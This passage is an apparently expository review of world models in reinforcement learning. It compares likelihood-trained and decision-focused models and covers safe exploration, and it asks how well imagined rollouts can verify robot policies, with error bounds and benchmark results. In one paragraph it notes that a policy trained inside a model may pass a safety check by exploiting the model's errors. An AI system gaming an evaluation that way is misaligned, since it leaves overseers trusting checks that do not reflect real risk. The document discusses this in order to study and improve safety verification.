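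Their method, SWEET, keeps a running estimate of the environment and a bound *U* on how far that estimate could be wrong about a policy's total reward or cost. While the estimate is still poor for the baseline, the agent follows the baseline with a few random actions mixed in. After that, it may use any policy whose predicted cost plus *U* is below the limit minus a small allowance for the random actions. For example, with a limit of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.01, a policy with a predicted cost of 0.05 qualifies if its *U* is 0.03, because 0.08 is below 0.09, but not if its *U* is 0.06. Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks the one with the largest *U*, because it will learn the most from that policy. It stops exploring when even the largest *U* is small.

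The owner can then set a new reward and a new constraint, and the agent plans for both without further exploration, even though the best policy under the new constraint may be one that the old constraint forbade. The theorem relies on the agent being able to mix policies. Suppose a forbidden policy has an expected cost of 0.7 and the baseline has 0.04. Following the forbidden policy on one trip in 11 gives an average cost of 0.1, which is within the limit if we ignore the small allowances. Huang and colleagues require *U* to be concave, so the uncertainty of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its parts. If the mixture's uncertainty is small, the forbidden policy's uncertainty can be at most 11 times as large.

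They prove that the method needs as many episodes as unconstrained methods, up to constant factors, both for small tables of states and for larger environments with a simple underlying structure. They claim "zero constraint violation" in the abstract, but this refers to the policy's expected cost in each episode. Individual episodes can still cause harm, at a rate that the limit allows. The agent learns about harmful states only through such episodes, and the method cannot work with a limit of exactly zero. Nakamura and colleagues also needed harmful data for the bag of sweets, and got it from 150 deliberate spills.

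### The price in capacity

A general model also has to store more. Grimm and colleagues measured the effect in 2020 by limiting the size of their models. In the simplest version, they replaced the full table of transition probabilities with the product of two thin tables, one with *S* rows and *k* columns and the other with *k* rows and *S* columns. For a grid of 100 squares (*S* = 100), the full table has 10,000 entries per action. With *k* = 10, the two thin tables together have 2,000, and every square's prediction must be a weighted mix of the same 10 patterns.

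The experiments compared a model fitted by likelihood with one fitted by value equivalence in Four Rooms and in Catch, a game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. Both models were fitted to data from a policy that picked actions uniformly at random, and the policy planned in each model was then run in the real environment. The value-equivalent model had to give correct Bellman updates for one policy per action and for the true value functions of a set of randomly generated policies. It led to better policies at every model size reported, and its advantage was largest for the smallest models. The same held on cart-pole, where both the model and the value functions were neural networks. There, the functions used to fit the value-equivalent model were random networks of the kind the agent could represent. Each result averages 30 runs.

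Both models learned from the same random data, so the gap comes from the loss and not from coverage, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of the two kinds of training. But Grimm and colleagues scored every policy on the reward that the models had trained on. The advantage would also shrink as the owner added functions, because the same thin tables would have to fit each new independent one.

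### When the model is large enough

If the model isn't too small, training it by likelihood can lead to better decisions than training it for the task, even on the original task. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove this for one-off decisions under uncertainty, such as how much stock to order. They call a family of models *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters gives exactly the true distribution, and *misspecified* otherwise.

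When the model family is well specified and there is enough data, fitting by likelihood and then optimising gives lower regret than tuning the parameters on the decision loss. This holds across the whole distribution of regret: the likelihood-fitted model is no more likely than the tuned one to exceed any given level. When the family is misspecified, the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the result to decisions with constraints and to decisions that depend on observed features, and their experiments on inventory and portfolio problems agree with it.

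An example shows where each advantage comes from. A building reserves lockers for each day's parcels. An empty locker costs 1 and a parcel without a locker costs 9, so the building should reserve just enough lockers to hold every parcel on 90% of days. In the model, daily parcels follow a bell curve with a known spread of 12 and an unknown average.

Suppose first that the bell curve is correct. Likelihood training estimates the average from every recorded day and adds 1.28 × 12 = 15.4 lockers. Decision-focused training moves the curve until its recommendation would have cost least on the recorded days, which is equivalent to finding the level that 10% of those days exceeded. That level depends mainly on the few busiest days, so the estimate is noisier. For large samples, its variance is about 2.9 times that of the likelihood estimate, and regret is roughly proportional to variance.

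Now suppose the curve is wrong, and 80% of days bring 10 parcels while 20% bring 40. The average is 16 and the spread is 12, so the likelihood model gives about 31 lockers. The best number is 40. Decision-focused training finds it by fitting an average of 24.6, which is far too high. The daily cost is then 24, compared with 32.6 for the likelihood model.

If the owner later decides that an empty locker and a turned-away parcel are equally bad, each model recommends its own predicted average. That is 24.6 lockers for the decision-focused model, at a cost of 14.8 a day, and 16 for the likelihood model, at a cost of 9.6. The best choice is 10 lockers, at a cost of 6.

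When the model is well specified, both kinds of regret shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so the extra regret from decision-focused training is temporary. When the model is misspecified, more data never corrects the likelihood model's recommendation of 31 lockers. A cautious developer who is sure that the task won't change might therefore prefer decision-focused training even with a fairly good model.

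Elmachtoub and colleagues assume smooth problems, many samples and a single decision, so their theorem doesn't transfer directly to a deep network that plans over many steps. It also doesn't cover small differences in finite data. In the route problem that Lee, Jin and Lee tested, a decision-focused loss did slightly better on the original task even where a linear predictor fitted well. Still, the theorem suggests that larger networks should gradually remove one of the main reasons for task focus. A model can also be misspecified for reasons unrelated to size, as with Wang's robot, which couldn't observe the speeds of obstacles.

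### Which goals force an accurate model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. Training such an agent's policy directly, without a model, therefore doesn't avoid the need to learn the environment's dynamics.

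The goals are simple. Each step of a goal asks the agent to bring about some state or action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to complete several steps in order, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the estimate recovered from the agent's policy differs from *P* by at most

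$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The lift reaches the right floor with probability *P* = 0.8. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.30 at depth 5, 0.085 at depth 50 and 0.027 at depth 500.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot calls the lift ten times and must choose between "the lift reaches the right floor at most *k* times" and "it does so more than *k* times". With *P* = 0.8, the chance of more than seven successes is 68%, and the chance of more than eight is 38%. A competent robot therefore switches from the second bet to the first between *k* = 7 and *k* = 8, and we can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.8. The robot never has to report a probability, and the argument doesn't depend on how it was trained.

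The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not cover agents with narrower abilities. They prove that if an agent pursues only goals that it must achieve with its next action, even perfect performance may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not cover a program like MuZero that maximises one score.

Even a general agent may not know about rare events, and many safety constraints are about such events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 50 is about 0.021, twice the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the transition can happen.

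The theorem requires the agent to keep its failure rate within a bound on every goal in the set, and real agents don't. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using recordings of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and their error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals, falling at about the theorem's rate.

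The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. For reuse, the main lesson is that what a capable agent must learn depends on the goals it can be given. It must have learned how floors get wet if wetness is part of the state and goals can involve it, but without such goals it is in the same position as the robot whose model treats every floor as dry.

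### Adding a general loss to a task-focused model

Both kinds of training have advantages, and *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) combines them by adding *self-supervised* losses to MuZero. The targets for these losses come from the observations, not the reward. One trains the model to reconstruct the image, a contrastive loss trains it to tell the real future frame from unrelated frames, and a self-predictive loss, like the consistency loss in TD-MPC2, trains it to predict its own future latent states.

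The experiments covered two kinds of change. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on new levels with the same aim. In Meta-World, agents controlling a simulated robot arm trained on 10 or 45 tasks and were then tested on tasks with rewards they had never seen.

| Test | What changes | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
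|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen (score from 0 to 1) | levels | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Meta-World, 10 training tasks | reward | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| Meta-World, 45 training tasks | reward | 17.7% | 18.5% |

The other two losses scored even higher in Procgen, with 0.63 for the contrastive loss and 0.64 for the self-predictive one. The agent with the contrastive loss needed only a third of the data to match plain MuZero's final score. These gains depended on varied data. The extra losses barely helped with 10 training levels but began to help a great deal at 100. Anand and colleagues also decoded the latent states into images. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero kept the character's exact position only for the current moment, while the version with reconstruction could still predict it several steps ahead.

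This complicates the idea that a model should learn only what the reward requires. The character's position clearly matters to the score in Chaser, so a value-equivalent model should have kept it. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complicated environments, even the parts that matter may be hard to learn from the reward alone.

None of this carried over to new rewards. After 10 million steps of practice on the new Meta-World tasks, agents with reconstruction had slightly higher success rates than those without (97.5% against 94.1% after training on 10 tasks, and 81.7% against 76.7% after training on 45). Over the whole practice period, though, reconstruction gave no advantage.

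Anand and colleagues offer several explanations, some involving the training loss and others the coverage of the data. The data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so they may not cover what the new tasks require. Training on the old rewards may also have biased the model towards features that mattered for the old tasks. In addition, the agents had to discover the new reward by trial and error, whereas Plan2Explore received the new reward function before it planned. Even with a perfect model of the arm, the agents wouldn't have known at first whether to open a drawer or close it. The Meta-World results are therefore only weak evidence that the combined model lacked the knowledge to transfer. The experiments included no new constraint.

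### Adding a task-focused loss to a general model

Other researchers start from a likelihood-trained model and add a value term. *Boosting World Models Learning via Latent-Space Value Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, uses this term to push the model to preserve whatever affects future returns. The term's weight adjusts automatically during training so that the model first learns the general rules of the environment and later concentrates on decisions. The term improved existing methods on Atari games and simulated control tasks with almost no extra computation. These benchmarks score an agent on the task it trains on, so they don't measure reuse.

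In *MrCoM*, Xiong, Mu and colleagues tested reuse directly, though only for one kind of new reward. Their model reconstructs observations and also has a value loss, which trains the predicted next state to have the same value as the actual one. Many training scenarios share the value function in this loss, which makes it less tied to one reward. Another term encourages part of the latent state to discard information that the agent's actions don't affect.

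They trained one model on data from three simulated bodies (a hopper, a walker and a running cheetah) with varying sizes and target speeds. They then chose one body, used the model to generate extra experience for it, and trained a policy on the result. In the hardest test, body sizes and target speeds varied over ranges twice as wide as in training. The normalised return was 48 for the hopper, 48 for the walker and 45 for the cheetah, compared with 37, 30 and 42 for DreamerV3.

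Results varied widely between random seeds, and the average for DreamerV3 on the hopper had a standard deviation of 25. Xiong and colleagues claim the best result in 11 of the 12 comparisons where both bodies and speeds varied, but their published averages support 10. When only the bodies varied, their model had the best average in 7 of 12. They removed the parts of the method one at a time, and the complete version did best. That supports the value loss, but giving the model a record of recent observations and actions had a larger effect. A new target speed is a mild change of reward, because the model already has to represent speed. Xiong and colleagues did not test a new constraint.

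Combining the losses can also bring back some of the problems of task focus. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes the same trend in self-driving research, where some systems fine-tune a pretrained model with rewards that penalise collisions. The survey warns that such rewards are often sparse or incomplete, which encourages a system to exploit a crude proxy for safety, and that image-quality metrics are unlikely to reveal the problem. It recommends reporting image quality and driving outcomes together.

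### Likelihood with a floor on the return

A different combination doesn't mix the losses at all. It fits the model by likelihood, but only among models that do well enough on the original task:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\log \hat M_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta)\ge\delta$$

Here *J*(θ) is the real return of the policy planned in the model, and δ is the lowest return the owner will accept. The robust objective of Sharma and colleagues has the same floor, but among models that meet it, favors a higher average return over a range of rewards. This objective favors more accurate prediction instead, so the owner doesn't have to say which rewards might come next.

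In their 2D-World example, one slip parameter has to serve two axes. Requiring a return near the best on the first reward keeps the parameter between about 1.5 and 2.5. Maximizing likelihood within that range gives 2.5, the value closest to the unconstrained likelihood estimate of 3.25. This describes the second axis, where the true slip is 5, better than the decision-focused value of about 1.5. But when the agent is at 10 on that axis, the model predicts that the next step will take it to 12.5, just short of the cliff at 13, while the real step takes it over the cliff to 15.

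The plain likelihood model would have stopped in time, so here the floor harms the new task while protecting the old one. If the model had a separate slip parameter for each axis, training on likelihood alone would meet the floor, and the agent would stop before the cliff. Such a model would probably also handle a constraint added later, as long as the training data recorded the quantities the constraint depends on.

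## Can such a model be used to check an agent?

The robot's owner may want a world model only to check a finished driving policy from another company. Before the policy runs in the building, the model can generate imagined trips under it so that someone can count how often the robot comes too close to a person.

Checking an agent demands more of a model than planning does. A planner only has to rank a few candidate plans correctly, and it can replan at the next step if a prediction is wrong. To check an agent, its owner needs a predicted violation rate close to the real one, for a policy that had no part in collecting the data. The model may never have been trained on a reward or cost that reflects the harm, and the new policy may take actions that the behaviour policy avoided. Decision-aware models are weak on all these points. MuZero's errors grew on policies from other stages of its own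 training, and in the short-route example, the value-equivalent model predicted a collision cost of 0 when the true cost was 0.5.

A check is also much less useful if the agent learned in the same model, because the policy may pass by exploiting the model's errors. It's better for the owner to use a model that the agent wasn't trained in, although two models fitted to the same recordings can still have the same gaps.

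### What would happen, and what would have happened

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a simulator that can produce "counterfactual" rollouts, and uses the word for systems that simulate several futures before a car commits to a path. In causal inference, that is predicting an *intervention*, meaning what will happen, and how often, if the agent takes a given action. A *counterfactual* in the strict sense concerns one past episode. For example, if a robot took corridor A this morning and hit a trolley, the counterfactual question is whether it would have hit something in corridor B, with everything else that morning unchanged.

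A model can perfectly predict the effects of interventions and still not show what would have happened on a particular trip if the robot had acted differently. Suppose a robot has a collision on 10% of trips through corridor A and 10% of trips through corridor B. In one building, both corridors are crowded on the same mornings, so a trip that failed in A would also have failed in B. In another, the crowd is never in both corridors at once, so a trip that failed in A would have been safe in B. The robot takes only one corridor per trip, so the records from the two buildings look the same, and the same transition model is best for both. If the recorded state includes where the crowd was, someone can find the counterfactual by replaying the morning from that state with the other action.

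Approving a policy only requires predicting the effects of interventions. An investigator who wants to know whether a different policy would have prevented a particular accident is asking a counterfactual question, and a model's accuracy in predicting transitions isn't enough to answer that.

### How far an imagined violation rate can be wrong

Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one, over every state and action that the policy meets. If two distributions are ε apart, we can sample them together so that the samples differ with probability ε. Suppose the real lift reaches the right floor with probability 0.80 and the modelled lift does so with probability 0.79. We can use the same random number between 0 and 1 to decide both outcomes. Both lifts reach the right floor if the number is below 0.79, and both robots end up in the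 queue if it is above 0.80, so the outcomes differ only in the 1% of cases in between.

Now run the policy in reality and in the model side by side, with draws matched in this way. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy acts the same in both, so at each step they part with a probability of at most ε. The chance that they have parted at any time in *H* steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is never more than *H*ε. If they haven't parted, everything that happened in one also happened in the other. For any event *E* that we can recognise from the states and actions of the trip, therefore,

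$$\left|P_{\text{real}}(E)-P_{\text{model}}(E)\right|\;\le\;H\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.001 and a trip of 100 steps, the margin is 10 percentage points, so a policy that breaks the rule on 5% of imagined trips may break it on up to 15% of real ones. Reducing the margin to one percentage point requires ε = 0.0001.

This bound doesn't depend on reward, so it covers any harm that the state records, including harms nobody considered during training. A likelihood loss directly pushes ε down, whereas the post-room model of the lift has an ε of 1, the worst possible value.

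The error bound ε must hold wherever the policy goes, which is hard to check because developers usually measure an average over the behaviour policy's data. Suppose a model is perfect on 98% of those data and off by 0.05 on the other 2%, which come from the loading dock. The average error is 0.001. A new policy that works only at the dock goes there 50 times as often, so the model's error is 0.05 at every step. Over 100 steps, *H*ε is 5, which gives no information because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. (The exact form, 1 − 0.95^100, gives 0.994, which is hardly better.) In general, if the new policy visits no state and action more than *C* times as often as the behaviour policy did, the margin is *HC* times the average error. In this example, the margin reaches 1 at *C* = 10.

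These are worst cases. Many prediction errors are unrelated to the harm in question, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. But an owner who relies on these effects needs evidence for them.

### Guarantees for one policy

One way to avoid the factor *C* is to measure the model's error on the states that the policy being checked visits. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a policy that an ordinary learning algorithm has already produced. They run it and use the recorded data to fit an autoencoder that maps continuous observations to a finite set of latent states. They also learn the transition probabilities between these states and a simplified copy of the policy that acts on them, called the *distilled* policy. The encoder copies safety labels such as "too close to a person" directly into the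 latent state, so compression can't lose them. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in a finite model, can then work out how likely the distilled policy is to fail.

Let *L* be the average total variation distance between the real and predicted next latent states, over the states that the distilled policy visits in reality. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the error in the calculated failure probability, averaged over those states, is at most

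$$\frac{\gamma\,L}{1-\gamma}$$

where failures further in the future count for less. They also show how to estimate *L* from recordings. By their formula, about 22,000 steps are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

The guarantee is sound but weak at common settings. The follow-up *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) reports losses for five small control tasks at γ = 0.99, where the bound multiplies the loss by 99. The last column below shows the result.

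| Task | Latent states | Failure probability in the model | Estimated limit on *L* | Resulting bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 7.0% | 0.13 | 13 |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0% | 0.38 | 38 |
| Cart Pole | 512 | 3.2% | 0.40 | 40 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 3.5% | 0.54 | 53 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.2% | 0.65 | 64 |

A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so none of these bounds limits anything. The models may be much better than the bounds imply. The estimate of *L* is the average of one minus the probability the model gave to the next state that occurred, so it counts ordinary chance as error. For the lift, a perfect model gives 0.8 to an outcome that happens 80% of the time and 0.2 to one that happens 20% of the time, so its estimated *L* is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The bound can be tight only where the next latent state is almost certain.

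The guarantees in the 2023 paper are also "only valid for" the distilled policy, so the owner has to deploy that copy and not the original. After any change, the owner must run the new policy and measure again. In DeepSPI, Delgrange and colleagues later proved a similar result for policies close to the behaviour policy, but it allows only tiny changes when γ is near 1.

An owner who must run the policy for 22,000 real steps anyway could just count its failures directly. The model is useful if the owner later wants to check the same policy for another labelled harm, or from a different starting point, without running it again. It doesn't help with a policy that is too dangerous to run.

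*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes what goes wrong when the policy keeps changing. A warehouse robot trains in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data never showed the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes certificates that the system updates as it collects data, so that a verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the system has evidence about it. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't include a working system.

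### Scoring robot policies in generated video

Robotics teams have evaluated policies in world models without formal guarantees. They run a policy inside a general world model trained to predict video and compare its success rate there with its rate on real robots.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) is the largest such comparison with real robots covered here. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of a two-armed robot's four cameras from the current images and the robot's planned poses. They tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. People judged whether each eight-second video ended in success. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success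 rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

The team then edited the scenes with an image editor and rebuilt them physically. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that scattered toys would matter least, a new tablecloth would matter more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would matter most. The correlation was 0.86, though over only four kinds of change. Altogether, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

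Later work reports similar agreement. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) use conventional simulators as the ground truth. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) use real robots.

| World model | Policies scored | Ground truth | Agreement | Error in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 | real robot | strong correlation | too low |
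| *PrimeSim* | 8 | simulator | correlation 0.99 | 2.8 points on average |
| Fine-tuned Wan 2.2, tested in *PrimeSim* | 8 | simulator | correlation 0.91 | 12 to 18 points too low for the three best policies |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 | simulator | rank correlation 0.94 | 7.1 points on average |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | real robots, 540 evaluations | correlation 0.98 | rankings almost entirely preserved |
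| *PlayWorld* | varied | real robot, 20 trials per policy | correlation 0.88 | least variable of the models compared |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 | real robot, 5 trials per task and policy | better than its baseline | too high |

A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the real success rates and still be wrong, for example if it predicts exactly half of every rate. Many of these studies also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real gap in success rate between it and any policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time, and the model predicts 50%, 60% and 20%. It has swapped the first two, which are 10 points apart, so the score is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067. This score helps a developer choose the best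 of several versions, but an owner with one policy and a limit on constraint violations needs accurate rates.

The model can score a policy too high or too low, so no single correction would remove the errors. Scores that are too high are the dangerous kind, and the problem seems to be worst for weak policies. In *DreamTrue*, the line fitted to the baseline model was *y* = 0.919*x* + 0.087, so a policy that never succeeds would get a score of about 9%. The baseline showed the robot completing tasks after grasps that had failed in reality. A likely cause is limited coverage in the training data, because demonstrations mostly show a closing gripper followed by a lifted object. *PlayWorld* partly supports this explanation. Its data came from a single policy, but that policy played freely with objects, and the model then predicted the results of very different policies and broadly reproduced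 their kinds of failure.

The generator's settings matter too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies in five world models on 17 tasks. With only two sampling steps (passes in which the generator refines its video), the models that used latents trained purely for reconstruction ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, reversing their real order. Two models with a different kind of latent kept the right order. Speeding up the generator to save money may therefore change the verdict on a policy.

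In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received the first image and the actions that each policy took, so the policy never had to react to the generated images. If a robot fumbles a grasp and tries again, the recorded actions include the second attempt, which may make the outcome easier to predict. Before deployment, an owner has no such recording, so the policy must choose its actions from the model's images, and errors can compound. The study also used GPT-5 to judge success, which could introduce further errors, particularly for harms that are hard to see in a video.

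### Right success rate, wrong failures

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a model used for evaluation should preserve the policies' ranking, success rates and risk profile. Most tests cover only ranking and success rates. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots in seven world models also fail in the same way as in the reference runs. They note that systems such as WorldEval and WorldGym compare policies by outcome, and that a matching outcome can hide a wrong explanation. In one example, the robot in the reference run drops a cloth that it should put in a basket, while the robot in the generated run tries to pick up the basket. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who saw only the generated run would try to fix the robot's choice of target instead of its grip.

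The benchmark uses 30 simulated tasks and two on a real humanoid robot, with 50 reference runs for each task and policy. On the two-armed simulated tasks, the models' predictions of how often each kind of failure would occur were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that tracked success rates best, were poor at predicting which policies fail at which stage.

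The test closest to a safety check looks for the conditions in which a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues ran it only in simulation. They moved, turned or resized objects until a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator dropped sharply, then tested the policy in the world models under the same pairs of conditions. Suppose success in the simulator falls from 80% to 20% when the basket moves ten centimetres, and a world model predicts a fall from 80% to 65%. The model predicts the right direction but misses 45 of the 60 points, and the owner would approve the policy for a layout in which it usually fails. On the two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change.

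None of these correlations concerns rare harm. A policy that causes harm 5% of the time will cause none in 36% of 20-trial tests on a real robot, and ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without an incident. The Gemini Robotics Team searched for failures instead of estimating their rate. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe, and kept only those in which nobody could tell, without running the policy, whether the robot would be safe. They found potentially unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples on the real robot. A failure found this way is useful even if the model's rates are wrong, because someone can confirm it on the real robot. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, particularly in a model that tends to make tasks look easier than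 they are.

### What a guaranteed-safe system would need

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes checking an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The model must represent both ordinary chance and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

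This is a much stricter standard than any decision-aware loss sets. The model has to contain every quantity in the specification and be right about actions the system has never taken. A value-equivalent model can fail both requirements even with unlimited data. A likelihood-trained video model may do better, but its developers rarely know ε for any states and actions, let alone all of them.

The main objection is that proving something about the model doesn't show that the model is accurate. If a verifier proves that a policy never causes harm in a model with a per-step error of ε = 0.001, the real chance of harm can still be 10% over 100 steps, and over 10,000 steps the bound doesn't rule out any probability of harm. A correct proof may also make people trust the model more than the evidence justifies.

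One response is to prove safety for many models at once. In *safe policy improvement*, as Delgrange explains, the system keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. The same test works for harm. If three plausible models give violation rates of 2%, 5% and 12%, the policy passes a limit of 15% and fails a limit of 10%. With little data, the set includes models that predict high violation rates, so almost no policy passes, which is the right response to poor coverage. But the method needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to large environments. It also gives no protection if every model in the set leaves out the same thing, such as wet floors.

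Size is another obstacle, because verifiers work best on small, explicit models, like those in the table of control tasks, which had at most 16,384 latent states. Delgrange points out that existing methods for verifying during learning assume an accurate model of the safety-relevant dynamics, known equations or a small problem, and that these assumptions fail in open environments. Delgrange proposes that a language model write small programs that describe a new situation, such as a blocked corridor. A verifier checks each program against the specification, and the agent then acts, collects experience and revises the program. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent. Only the new experience can show whether a program describes the real corridor, because the verifier checks the program only against the specification.

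The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that a model could also be recovered from a capable agent's choices. That model would miss whatever the agent misses, including the rare events that safety checks are often meant to catch.

### Tests before reuse

An owner can't measure ε in every state, but some experiments would expose many of these failures before the model judges a new agent.

The owner should first score policies that collected none of the training data, letting each one react to the model's predictions. Some should be deliberately bad. If a policy causes harm on 30% of trips, it takes only a few dozen trials to reveal an optimistic model, but with a good policy it could take thousands. The owner should compare the model's results with real trials on the rates, the kinds of failure and, as in WorldFailBench, pairs of conditions between which a policy stops working. With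 20 real trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 22 points either way, and with 400 it is uncertain by about 5. If the model does badly, comparing it with a model of the same size trained by likelihood on the same data can help to show whether the loss or the data coverage is at fault.

Next, the owner should test whether the model can predict harms that played no part in its training. Someone labels a set of recordings for several harms, such as wet floors, blocked fire doors and hot surfaces, and fits one small classifier per harm to the model's latent states and another to the raw observations. If the classifier detects a wet floor from the raw observations but not from the latent states, the encoder has dropped that information. If it detects the wet floor from neither, the building needs another sensor. The owner should repeat the test on states imagined 10 or 20 steps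 ahead, to catch prediction gaps like the one in the rice experiment, and compare each score with that of always answering "safe".

Finally, someone should make the robot take actions that the behaviour policy would rarely choose, starting from states in the recordings and using a dummy in place of a person where necessary. The owner then compares the results with the model's predictions and sorts the errors by how rare the action was, since an overall average can hide large errors on rare actions. Suppose the model is off by 0.001 on common actions and by 0.05 on rare ones, and the new policy takes rare actions 20% of the time. Its average error is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108. Over a 10-step manoeuvre, the predicted violation rate could be wrong by up to 11 percentage points. Over a 100-step trip, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, so the owner would need more recordings of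 the rare actions before using the model to approve the policy for whole trips.
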